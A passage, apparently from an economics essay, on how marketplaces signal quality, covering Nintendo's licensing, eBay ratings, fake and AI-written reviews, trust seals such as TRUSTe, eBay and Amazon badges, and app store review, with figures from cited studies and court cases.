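Competition did not lower the royalty. According to Evans and colleagues, Sega charged virtually the same as Nintendo. Nintendo also did not permanently stop making cartridges. Nintendo of America's *License Agreement for Game Boy Advance*, a handheld console released in 2001, still refers to a schedule of purchase prices and minimum order quantities.

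### Did the gate restore trust?

Nintendo defended its controls by arguing that Americans would not have bought video games again unless someone kept out the bad ones. Sales did recover. By 1989 Nintendo games alone were selling at a rate of 50 million cartridges a year, about two and a half times Smith's estimate for the whole market in 1985. A comparison with home computers, for which anyone could publish games, also supports Nintendo's argument. In the 1990s console games outsold computer games by two to one in copies and four to one in revenue, although there were nearly ten times as many computer titles. On those figures, the average console title sold roughly twenty times as many copies, at about twice the price. But people copied computer games more easily, and many computer owners had bought the machine for other purposes, so controls on publishing can explain only part of the gap.

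The licence contributed less to the early recovery. Nintendo had signed only four outside developers by the American launch, all Japanese, and had itself made *Super Mario Bros.*, the game that sold the console. Most of the big American publishers stayed away until the NES was already a success, so there were few outside games to keep out in the first year or so. In Japan, the console led the market without a lockout chip, though Nintendo did license publishers there.

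The licence probably did more after 1987, when the console was successful and, without controls, would have attracted the same rush of toy and film companies as the Atari 2600. Nintendo's limits prevented another glut of unsold cartridges, which gave shops a reason to stock games again. It is harder to tell how much buyers came to trust the seal itself, because they could also rely on Nintendo's own games, friends or magazines.

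### Terms for quality and terms for Nintendo

Content approval and the deposit were mainly safeguards against bad games. If every game had been excellent, approval would have mattered little except on questions of taste, and the deposit would rarely have cost anyone money. The limit on titles would still have helped to prevent a glut, but it was crude, since it held back skilled publishers as much as careless ones until Nintendo made exceptions.

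Nintendo's monopoly on making cartridges let it keep the key secret, keep the cartridges reliable and know how many were coming. It also let Nintendo limit its competitors' supply of cartridges and earn money on copies that shops never sold. An outside factory could have made the cartridges and reported the numbers, but with more risk that someone would leak the key.

The royalty did not directly improve quality, but some of the money made consoles cheaper for buyers. Nintendo lost money on the NES at its launch price of $249. In 1993, by contrast, the company 3DO charged publishers about a fifth of the usual royalty and left other companies to make its console. Those manufacturers had no income from games to offset a low price, so they charged $700 when rival consoles cost $150 to $200, and the console failed. The comparison supports charging publishers some royalty, but it does not show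 that 20% was the right rate. App store operators later used a similar argument to justify their commissions, though they usually did not sell devices at a loss.

Exclusivity and the control of shop prices benefited almost no one but Nintendo. The two-year rule applied only after Nintendo had approved a game and put it on sale, so keeping the game from Sega's customers made Sega's console less attractive without improving the game. Klein and Leffler's argument that a good product must sell for more than it costs might justify protecting the margin on games, where an unknown publisher could cheat on quality. But the states complained about the price of the console, which Nintendo made itself and whose quality nobody was questioning.

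## Ratings and reviews on open marketplaces, 1995 to 2026

eBay, which opened as an online auction site in 1995, took the opposite approach to Nintendo's. Anyone could register and sell, the company did not inspect the goods, and buyers usually paid first and then waited for the parcel. Instead of a gate, eBay had a reputation system, a public record of past buyers' ratings that later buyers use to choose sellers or products. The customers do the checking, but only after paying, so a bad seller has to disappoint somebody before the record shows it.

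### eBay's feedback score

After each eBay auction, the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. Only people who had completed an auction together could leave ratings. eBay subtracted the number of different users who had rated a seller negatively from the number who had rated the seller positively, and displayed the result on each of the seller's listings.

The score rewarded volume as well as honesty. A seller with 2,000 positives and 40 negatives had a score of 1,960, far above the score of a seller with 200 positives and no negatives. Buyers had to click on the score to see the negatives until 2003, when eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside it.

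### What a good record was worth

Sellers with long records often also take better photographs and answer email faster, so comparing sellers' prices cannot isolate the effect of ratings. At least 15 early studies tried this comparison, and they disagreed about how much ratings mattered. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one person sell under both an established account and new ones.

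That person was a co-author, John Swanson, a postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and a single negative. He put together 200 pairs of lots of vintage postcards, matched by subject and value. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names. Both lots had the same starting price and service, and he listed them in different weeks so that bidders would not notice the pairing.

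The seller sold 63% of its lots under its usual name and 56% under new names. Allowing for the unsold lots, the team estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established seller. The estimate is rough because it rests on 198 usable pairs, and its 95% range runs from just below zero to almost 19%.

A second experiment tested the effect of complaints. The researchers used invented buyer accounts to buy lots from three of the new sellers, then left one or two negative ratings saying that the item was not as described. In 35 further pairs, the complaints made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay. Bidders may not have clicked through to read them. The complaints would also have justified only a small discount. On one day in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no negative or neutral ones had a problem in 0.7% of their sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one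 earlier negative or neutral rating. Even if every problem meant losing the full price of a $13 lot, the extra risk would justify a discount of only about 23 cents, which is too small to detect reliably with 35 pairs.

Sellers who had been trading for longer seem to have suffered more from a complaint. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week after the first negative rating. Later negatives did much less harm and arrived 25% faster than the first. A seller who has already lost a spotless record has less to protect and may take less care, which fits Klein and Leffler's argument. But the ratings were not random, and some sellers may have been getting careless before the first complaint.

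### Why almost everyone had a good score

Resnick and colleagues found that buyers gave sellers a negative rating in only 1% of sales. The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis later found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and that a seller at the 10th percentile had 98.21%. A 98% rating, which a buyer might take for excellent, therefore put a seller in the bottom tenth.

One reason was fear of revenge. A buyer who complained could get a negative rating in return, which mattered to anyone who also sold, because eBay combined a person's ratings from buying and selling into one score. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. The economist Maryam Saeedi and her co-authors found that the overall quality of the marketplace improved afterwards.

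Only about half of eBay buyers left feedback, and dissatisfied buyers were less likely to do so. In *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015), Nosko and Tadelis accounted for this silence by dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales. Suppose two sellers each have 99 positive ratings and one negative, but one made 110 sales and the other 200. eBay's page showed 99% for both, while the new measure gives the first 90% and the second about 50%. When eBay used the measure to rank search results for a random group of buyers, those buyers were more likely to buy again. The measure did not depend on more buyers complaining, and because sellers could not see it, they had no reason to pester buyers for praise.

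Retaliation and missing ratings explain much less of the rise in ratings on a large online labour market, where employers hire people for remote work such as programming. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes a system in which neither side sees its rating until both have rated or 14 days have passed, so workers cannot retaliate against a bad rating with one of their own. About 82% of employers left a rating. Even so, the average rose from 3.74 stars at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect five stars rose from 33% to 85%.

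Public ratings might have risen because workers improved, so the researchers compared them with private ratings, which the platform had begun collecting from employers and did not show to workers or other employers. Private ratings fell over the period while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars.

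The researchers also trained a model on early written comments to predict the star ratings that accompanied them, then applied it to later comments. The comments had become more positive, but this accounted for less than half of the rise in stars. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

After ten months, the platform began publishing the private ratings as averages over batches of jobs, so workers generally could not tell which employer had given which rating. Employers therefore had little reason to fear retaliation, but the ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of the written comments hardly changed. The most likely explanation is that employers did not want to damage a worker's prospects. Such leniency reinforces itself, because once most workers have five stars, four stars counts as a serious criticism, and a mildly disappointed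 employer who does not want to do serious harm gives five.

Filippas and colleagues found that average ratings rose in all five marketplaces for which they had data over time. They expect ratings to inflate less where people rate a product or a restaurant and never deal with the person behind it, which may be why ratings on Amazon and Yelp are more spread out.

### Starting again under a new name

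On eBay, a seller with a bad score could register again and start from zero, so cheats never had to keep a score that buyers trusted less than a newcomer's. For ratings to deter cheating, buyers therefore have to treat newcomers worse than sellers with a good record, much as new sellers in Shapiro's model must start at a loss. eBay marked newcomers with a sunglasses icon beside their names for 30 days.

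At the 8.1% measured in the postcard experiment, the handicap costs a new seller about $1.05 on a $13 lot. Someone who takes $13 and keeps the postcards would need to make about a dozen sales at the newcomer's price before the handicap cancelled the gain. Complaints appear only after parcels fail to arrive, and by then a new seller may have taken fifty payments. Losing a dollar a sale will not deter this kind of fraud, and honest newcomers lose the same amount.

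The handicap need not last long, at least for honest sellers. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, estimated that 25 transactions are enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood, even though eBay's ratings are biased. A busy shop makes that many sales in a day or two, but an occasional seller may never make that many.

In an earlier version of their study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) argued that some sellers build up favourable feedback by buying before they sell, and eBay's records were broadly consistent with this. A few cheap purchases could quickly make a new account look experienced. A marketplace can make it harder to trade under a new name by checking identity papers or requiring a deposit, which Nintendo's prepaid order effectively was, but this gives up some of the openness that attracted small sellers.

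### Paying for praise

Resnick and his colleagues had planted false complaints with a few purchases and some invented accounts, and businesses could plant false praise the same way. How much money and effort a fake review takes depends mainly on what the marketplace requires of reviewers. Yelp, where people review restaurants and other local businesses, does not ask for proof of purchase, so a fake review there takes little more than an account and a few minutes of writing.

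In *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016), Michael Luca and Georgios Zervas analyzed 316,415 Yelp reviews of 3,625 Boston-area restaurants (sample described by the radio station WUWF in 2013, when the work first circulated). They could not tell which reviews were fake, so they used the roughly 16% that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious as a proxy. This measure includes some honest reviews and misses fakes that got past the filter.

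The pattern of filtered reviews suggests which restaurants cheated. According to Boston University, where Zervas taught marketing, restaurants trying to offset bad reviews cheated the most, and chains were the least likely to cheat. Customers already know what to expect from a chain, so it gains less from a better rating. Some restaurants also posted negative reviews of competitors.

Amazon labels a review as a "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there, which should make fake reviews expensive. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) shows how sellers obtained them anyway. Sellers posted photographs of their products in private Facebook groups. A member who wanted one searched Amazon for keywords the seller supplied, bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. Sellers offered an extra payment,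 averaging $6.24, on about 15% of products. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on a typical day, with about 16,000 members each.

Their assistants picked roughly 1,500 products from these groups, and the team tracked them on Amazon. Average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, weekly reviews nearly doubled, and sales went from about 16 units a week to about 20. Some of the sellers also advertised more or cut prices, which may explain part of these increases. The researchers used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of the reviews, and found that it was large.

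Only 94 of the products with bought reviews were in their first month on Amazon, so few sellers were using fake reviews to help newcomers get started. Fake reviews would do less harm if they mainly helped good new products, which can keep their customers once people have tried them. After sellers stopped buying reviews, the share of one-star ratings rose by about 70%, and it rose most for products listed for less than 60 days. Some of those ratings may come from buyers who expected too much of an ordinary product, but they had still paid for something worse than its rating suggested. A working paper reported in Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022) estimated that fake reviews cost shoppers 12 cents for every dollar spent.

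Amazon found many of the fakes, deleting about 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on similar ones. However, half of the deleted reviews had been up for at least 53 days, while half of the sellers' campaigns lasted six days or less. Sellers had therefore already made the sales by the time they lost the reviews. Their products also kept their better positions in search results for at least two months, and the researchers saw no sign that Amazon banned sellers or moved their products down in the results.

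### Reviews written by AI

Sellers who buy reviews on Amazon spend most of the money on the product itself, which they have to give away, so using AI to write the text saves them relatively little. AI saves far more on sites where anyone can post without buying anything, or when the product is digital and another copy costs nothing.

Trustpilot, a site for reviews of companies, publishes verified reviews, which it can link to a real transaction, and unverified reviews, which it cannot. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) draws on 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024. It compares the two kinds in the week before and the week after each of ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Verified reviews stayed much the same. The one-star share of unverified reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the five-star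 share fell by 0.46 points. New models accounted for most of the change and price cuts for little.

The researchers think companies use AI to attack their competitors more than to praise themselves. Trustpilot may also be better at catching fake praise, so that mostly the attacks remain. The evidence that AI wrote the extra reviews is indirect. The reviews did not become longer or more alike, though one might expect machine-written text to do so, and two of the ten dates concerned only models for live conversation, which a reviewer would hardly need. The figures would also include genuine customers who asked ChatGPT to help with a complaint. Still, the timing is hard to explain without AI playing some part. The study measures only the change within a week of each date, so the total number of AI-written reviews could be much larger.

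Fake reviews are hard to detect from their wording. Hollenbeck, one of the researchers on the Amazon study, told Nautilus (*How can we spot fake product reviews?*) that software trained to do this does not work well because paid reviewers try hard to sound authentic. AI makes sounding authentic easier. His team had more success looking at which accounts review which products. Sellers have to buy reviews from a relatively small pool of people, he said, so the same accounts turn up under many unrelated products. AI does not hide that pattern unless the seller can also get a large supply of believable accounts.

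Stores have also been using AI to catch fake reviews. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* reports that Apple processed more than 1.3 billion ratings and reviews in 2025 and blocked close to 195 million of them as fraudulent, about 15%, using software and human reviewers. Trustpilot removes about 6%. The difference may reflect more fraud in Apple's store or a stricter filter. Apple's count also doesn't show how many fakes got through. If Apple caught nine in ten, about 22 million remained, or 2% of the ratings and reviews customers saw. If it caught half, another 195 million remained, nearly 18%.

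### The American rule

In August 2024 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule against fake reviews, which took effect that October. Businesses may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product, and the rule expressly covers AI-generated reviews. Businesses also may not pay for reviews on condition that the reviews are positive, or negative about a competitor, a ban that covers the refund offers on Facebook. Fake reviews were already illegal as a deceptive practice, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it much harder for the FTC to recover money from offenders. Under the rule, the FTC can ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 for each knowing violation.

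Enforcement began with warning letters, which the FTC sent in December 2025 to ten companies that it thought might be breaking the rule. The same month it cancelled a 2024 order that had barred Rytr from offering an AI writing tool that could produce detailed reviews from very little input. The FTC held that its complaint had not shown a breach of the law and that the order burdened AI innovation. The rule still applies to businesses that post the reviews, but it is most likely to deter companies with a US address and a reputation to lose. Almost none of the Amazon products in the Facebook groups came from well-known brands.

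## Trust seals and marketplace badges, 1997 to 2026

Buyers on eBay judge a seller after the sale, whereas the issuer of a seal judges the seller in advance, so even a newcomer can earn one. A seal is informative only if good sellers are more likely to hold it than bad ones. If an issuer accepted 60% of both good and bad sellers, buyers would learn nothing from its seal.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety company founded in the 1890s, tests samples of a product before the maker may use the UL mark. It then sends inspectors to the factory to check that the maker has not switched to cheaper parts. This works for toasters because laboratory tests reveal the dangerous faults, and the toasters sold are nearly identical to the samples tested.

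Good Housekeeping magazine tests the products that carry its seal and promises a refund or replacement if one proves defective within a set period. Buyers do not need to know how careful the tests are, because mistakes cost the magazine money. Suppose the maker of a shoddy product offers $1,000 for a seal, and 500 customers would later claim $10 each. An issuer that pays refunds would lose $4,000, while one that promised nothing would keep the $1,000. But refunds deter an issuer from approving bad products only if buyers notice the defects.

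Privacy seals, which appeared on websites from 1997, covered practices that were hard to check. A visitor who enters her email address cannot see whether the site's owner sells it, and if spam arrives she cannot tell which site sold her address. The owner can also change the site's practices overnight. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, charged members up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on members' assessments of their own practices. In 1999 the FTC endorsed such seals as an alternative to regulation.

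### Edelman's study of TRUSTe

In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with TRUSTe's seal deserved more trust than sites without it. He matched about half a million of the most visited websites, as ranked by a large American internet provider, against TRUSTe's January 2006 member list.

To find out how the sites behaved, Edelman used ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. Its software entered a different email address in every web form it found, then counted the messages that arrived at each address. It also downloaded the programs that sites offered, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups, attacks on the visitor's browser and links to bad sites. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

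| Sites in the sample | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Of the 924 TRUSTe seals in the sample, 50 went to untrustworthy sites, whereas about 23 would be expected if TRUSTe had handed them out at random.

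TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms. The link between the seal and bad behaviour was weaker among these sites but still statistically significant. It also remained after adjustments for traffic and for whether a site's address ended in .com or .org.

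The size of the gap between sites with and without the seal is less certain. Of TRUSTe's 1,554 members in January 2006, including those with too few visitors to be in the sample, 3.4% were untrustworthy. That is closer to the 2.5% for sites without the seal, though Edelman had no figure for uncertified sites with equally few visitors.

He also found that the membership had got worse. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% two years later and 3.4% in 2006. However, he judged all of them by their behaviour at the time of the study, so a site that turned bad after joining counted as bad from the start.

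TRUSTe replied on its blog that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but not an authority on privacy. It said an accreditation program will err on the side of trusting companies, while SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way. Edelman had singled out four TRUSTe members with especially bad practices. TRUSTe said two of them had left the program and a database error had put a third on its list.

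TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a member sent or what its software did, so TRUSTe may have applied them correctly to some of the sites that SiteAdvisor failed. One of the four members, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and giving it one email address brought in 485 messages a week. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, a blog post by Edelman, argued that users would mostly side with SiteAdvisor when the two disagreed. That seems right, since few visitors would have read TRUSTe's rules before trusting its seal.

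### Why bad sites wanted the seal

In the app store example, if buyers believed the seal, it would be worth up to 3 a copy to a good maker but up to 8 to a junk maker. If the seal costs 5 a copy and nobody checks, only junk makers buy it. Viscusi's result that the highest-quality sellers certify first depends on a check that bad sellers fail.

TRUSTe earned a fee from every site it accepted and nothing from those it refused, so it had little short-run reason to be strict. By Edelman's account, it revoked two seals in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it cleared Gratis Internet after users complained. New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million people.

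Charging applicants does not explain everything, because Underwriters Laboratories charges manufacturers too. BBBOnLine, the online arm of the Better Business Bureaus, a network of local business associations, also charged up to $7,000 a year for its privacy seal. But it required applicants to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints, and it assessed them in detail. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about 7 expected by chance, though these numbers are too small to be sure of the difference.

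BBBOnLine's care also kept its privacy seal program small. It had issued only 631 seals and had a backlog of applications, and it later stopped accepting new applicants. Its less demanding "Reliability" seal had about 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy.

Hundreds of sites renewed TRUSTe's seal every year. A site can measure whether a seal is worth the fee by showing it to a random half of its visitors, so the seal probably did attract customers. Visitors should eventually have learned to ignore it, and members would then have stopped paying, but Edelman suggests that some visitors learned slowly and others trusted the seal no matter what. The early members were reputable and gave the seal a good name, which benefited the worse sites that joined later.

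The FTC brought a case against TRUSTe in November 2014, alleging that the company had told the public it recertified its members every year but had skipped the check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also not made its members stop describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. It settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

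That comes to less than $200 per missed check, while some members paid thousands of dollars a year. The FTC (2015) finalized the order the following March. The order prohibited TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certified sites, and future violations could cost up to $16,000 each. It did not require TRUSTe to raise its standards, so the company could comply with a light check if it described the check honestly.

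### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

Even a careful certifier may not want to publish everything it learns. Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* that, in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimum standard.

Suppose there are 100 harmless apps, worth anything from 0 to 10 to a buyer and spread evenly over that range, and enough harmful ones that nobody will pay for an uncertified app. If a certifier gives every harmless app the same pass mark, buyers will pay 5 for a certified app, the average worth, so the certifier can charge each maker nearly 5 and collect about 500. If it published exact scores instead, each app would sell for what it was worth, and makers whose apps were worth less than the fee would not apply. The most profitable single fee would still be 5, but only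 the makers of the better half would pay it, so the certifier would collect 250.

Under the pass mark, the best app sells for 5 although it is worth 10, and the fee takes nearly all of the 5. The example leaves out the cost of making apps. A maker who needed 7 to stay in business would leave, as sellers do in Akerlof's market. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, account for this by making a seller's cost depend on quality. In their model, the certifier's most profitable design still leaves buyers only partly informed, because only some sellers get information about their products' quality. Lizzeri also found that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

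Underwriters Laboratories gives only pass or fail and usually keeps the exact results confidential. This practice does not prove that a certifier is greedy. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on why certifiers do this, argues that simple marks can leave the public better informed, because a middling firm that would not pay to advertise a score of 60 may apply for a pass.

### A label that a third of the lemons pass

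How much a pass mark helps also depends on how many bad products there are. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 330 people recruited online. Each participant judged whether ten skin lesions were cancerous, whether to approve ten loans and whether ten hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. They earned about ten cents for each correct answer.

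Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the condition. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system but also for one lemon in three, as if those lemons had done well on a benchmark and then failed in use. These six conditions had 50 people each. In a seventh, 30 people faced nine lemons but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the one good system with certainty. The systems changed after every decision, so participants could not find a good one and keep using it.

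The researchers assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own, so delegating helps only if the chosen system is likely to do better. The expected accuracies in the table are calculated from the study's design, and the last column shows the measured gain from seeing the scores.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a random choice | Accuracy of a choice with a high score | Extra correct answers in ten |
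|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |

In all three conditions, every good system and a third of the lemons had a high score, so the score was equally reliable. With three lemons, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good, but with nine lemons, only one of the four was. This is the same effect as in the store whose staff wrongly admit one junk app in ten.

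Participants used the scores sensibly to choose between systems, and the scores made up for most of the damage when the number of bad systems ("lemons") doubled to six. But the scores did not change how often participants delegated. With nine lemons, participants with and without scores still delegated about a third of their decisions, although even a high-scoring system was much less likely to be right than they were. They underestimated the number of lemons when lemons were common and overestimated it when they were rare, and 30 rounds of feedback hardly corrected these estimates.

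Participants who could identify the good system with certainty answered about three more questions in ten correctly than those who saw only names. But they delegated only 58% of their decisions, and earned on average 147 fewer coins than if they had delegated all of them. The researchers suggest that overconfidence, distrust of AI and a wish to stay in control may explain why they didn't delegate more.

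A lemon in the experiment was worse than a coin toss, which is rarely true of a poor app, so a bad choice carried an unusually large penalty. Prices were fixed and the simulated sellers could not react, whereas real sellers would work to get the high score. Such efforts are a problem for any mark that a seller can earn without being good, including the new marks for human-made books and music.

### eBay's Top Rated Seller badge

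A marketplace can issue badges without requiring sellers to apply. eBay has a record of every sale, so it can calculate which sellers qualify. It earns a commission on sales and doesn't charge for the badge, so it may lose commissions if a bad seller with a badge drives away buyers who would have bought from others.

In 2009 eBay replaced its old badge for established sellers with a stricter one, Top Rated Seller, and many sellers lost their badges. *Certification, Reputation and Entry* (Hui, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) compared many kinds of goods and found that more new sellers entered after the change, especially where more of the existing sellers had lost the badge. The entrants included more very good and more very bad sellers than before.

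A stricter badge can attract new sellers even though it is harder to earn. Suppose a third of sellers have a quality of 9, a third 7 and a third 4, and buyers pay each seller the average quality of the seller's group, badged or unbadged. If the top two thirds have a badge, badged sellers get 8 and the rest get 4. If only the top third have it, badged sellers get 9 and the rest get 5.5, because the 7s are now among them. The best sellers gain 1 and the worst gain 1.5, while the middle ones lose 2.5. The stricter badge therefore makes the market more attractive to very good sellers, who can expect to earn it, and to bad ones, whom buyers now confuse with better sellers.

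Some existing eBay sellers improved their service to keep the badge, and overall quality rose slightly, according to a 2018 draft by Hui and colleagues. The stricter badge was useful, but it did not keep out bad sellers, so a marketplace that wants fewer of them needs another control.

In *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, Elfenbein and co-authors found that the badge on eBay's British site most helped sellers in crowded categories where few others had one, and sellers with short records. Ratings help sellers with short records least. However, a seller needs some sales before eBay can judge them, so a complete newcomer still has to start without the badge.

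### Amazon's Prime label

Amazon's Prime label marks products that Prime subscribers can get with fast, free delivery, so buyers learn little about the product from it. In December 2021 Italy's competition authority fined Amazon €1.128 billion for giving the label only to sellers who paid to use Amazon's own warehousing and delivery service, Fulfilment by Amazon.

Amazon's Prime label helped sellers reach its most loyal and highest-spending customers, more than 7 million people in Italy, according to Post & Parcel's *Amazon fined € 1,128 billion by Italian Competition Authority* (the comma is a decimal point). Sellers also needed the label to take part in promotions such as Black Friday. Amazon set less strict performance requirements for sellers who used its warehouses than for other sellers, according to heise online's *Italy*.

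Amazon had some reason for these terms. It can control how fast a parcel leaves its own warehouse, and it makes little sense to penalize a seller for deliveries that Amazon handles. But it could have set a delivery standard and given the label to anyone who met it. A rival warehouse that delivered as fast as Amazon's could not earn the label for its clients, so sellers had a strong reason to switch to Amazon's. Nintendo had a similar conflict of interest over its gold seal.

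A court in Rome upheld the finding of abuse on 2 September 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *Abuse of dominant position and self-preferencing*. The court struck out a 50% surcharge because the authority had justified it only by citing Amazon's large worldwide turnover. The authority then recalculated the fine at €752.4 million.

Amazon maintained that it should pay nothing, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon to Challenge Italian Antitrust Fine Reduction in Court* (2026). The Italian site TecnoAndroid reported that both Amazon and the authority had appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. In June 2026 the newspaper La Repubblica reported in *Maxi multa contro Amazon* that the Constitutional Court would rule on a fine against Amazon, apparently this one. Amazon argues that the authority brought its charges too late under a 90-day limit that the EU's Court of Justice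 considers too rigid.

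## App store review, 2008 to 2025

Apple's App Store opened in July 2008 with about 500 apps, few enough for Apple to choose them one by one. The store combined approval before release, like Nintendo's, with customer ratings like eBay's. By 2021 it held about 2 million apps. In a trial that year, Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's commissions and its control over how apps reach iPhones. Evidence from the trial made much of the review process public.

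Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in *Rule 52 Order After Trial on the Merits* (2021) that Apple strained to describe such a large store as curated. By then an app only had to comply with guidelines that Apple first published in 2010. A mediocre app can comply, so review sets a minimum standard, and ratings and search rankings have to sort the apps that pass.

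Google's store opened as Android Market a few months after Apple's, and at first developers could publish there without prior approval. Google later added automated scans and, in 2015, human reviewers, so submissions now go through roughly the same steps at both companies.

### From account to approval

A developer first opens an account, which costs $99 a year at Apple and $25 once at Google. Both companies ask for proof of identity. The fee covers any number of apps, so someone who submits 100 apps a year to Apple pays about a dollar for each, whereas a Nintendo licensee had to pay more money upfront for every game.

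The account does more to control developers than the fee does. Apple gives each registered developer a certificate, a piece of cryptographic data that identifies its holder, for signing app code. iPhones won't run code from unknown signers, and Apple can trace a malicious app to the account that signed it and close that account. In 2025 Apple refused more than 138,000 applications for developer accounts and closed 193,000 accounts over fraud concerns, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). It admitted over 306,000 new developers that year. Closing an established company's account would end its whole iPhone business, but a fraudster loses $99 and has to find another identity.

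Since November 2023, Google has required anyone who opens a personal developer account, rather than a company account, to run a closed test before publishing an app. The test originally required 20 people to keep the app for 14 days in a row, and Google cut the number to 12 in December 2024. The rule delays honest beginners by two weeks. A group with a dozen spare accounts can fake the test, but it still has to wait two weeks each time Google closes one of its developer accounts.

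Software then examines each submission. Apple's main tool at the time of the trial, Mercury, ran two kinds of check, according to MacRumors' *Apple Rejected Approximately 35% of Apps Submitted to App Store* (2021). Static analysis examines details such as the app's size, description and requested permissions without running the app. Dynamic analysis runs the app and records what it does, such as which files it opens and whether it tries to use the camera.

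A human reviewer then checks that the app does what its description promises and that its permissions make sense. A noughts-and-crosses game that asks for health data will probably fail. The iPhone's operating system already stops an app from doing anything its user has not allowed, but users often allow things by mistake. For example, someone may give a fake dating app access to her photos, which the app can then encrypt and hold for ransom. The operating system cannot tell that app from a real dating app, but a reviewer sometimes can. A reviewer may also notice new tricks that the software does not recognise from past cases.

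Apple promises to finish half of all reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48, and claimed at the trial that it finished 96% within 24. A developer whose app is rejected can change it and resubmit it, or appeal. According to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*, there were fewer than 17,500 appeals on the 2019 figures. Appeals may have been rare because most rejections were correct, but changing an app is also often quicker than appealing.

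### Twelve minutes an app

Apple had 500 human reviewers for 100,000 submissions a week, according to its trial documents. That is 40 submissions per reviewer per day, or 12 minutes each in an eight-hour day. If software had rejected every submission that failed, about a third of the total, reviewers would have had 18 minutes for each of the rest. Trystan Kosmynka, who ran the review team, testified that some reviews take hours and some "up to a minute", according to AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display*. A minute may be enough for the many submissions that are small updates to existing apps, but 12 minutes is too short to find out whether a language course works.

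By 2025 submissions had grown to 9.1 million a year, or about 175,000 a week, an increase Apple attributed to AI development tools. A staff of 500 would have had less than 7 minutes for each submission, and Apple would have needed about 875 reviewers to keep the average at 12 minutes. Apple did not say how many reviewers it had, but it said that AI now helps them by spotting apps that resemble one another and flagging suspicious changes in updates.

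A review team can fall badly behind before submissions exceed its capacity. Suppose a store can review 100 builds (versions of an app) a day, and that builds arrive at random and take varying times to review. In the simplest queueing model, the average time in days from submission to decision is 1 divided by the spare capacity in builds per day. With 80 arrivals a day, the average is a twentieth of a day, or 72 minutes. With 99, it is a full day, because the time reviewers spend idle when few builds arrive can't be saved for when many do. With 110, the backlog grows by ten builds a day and reaches 300 builds, or three days' work, after a month.

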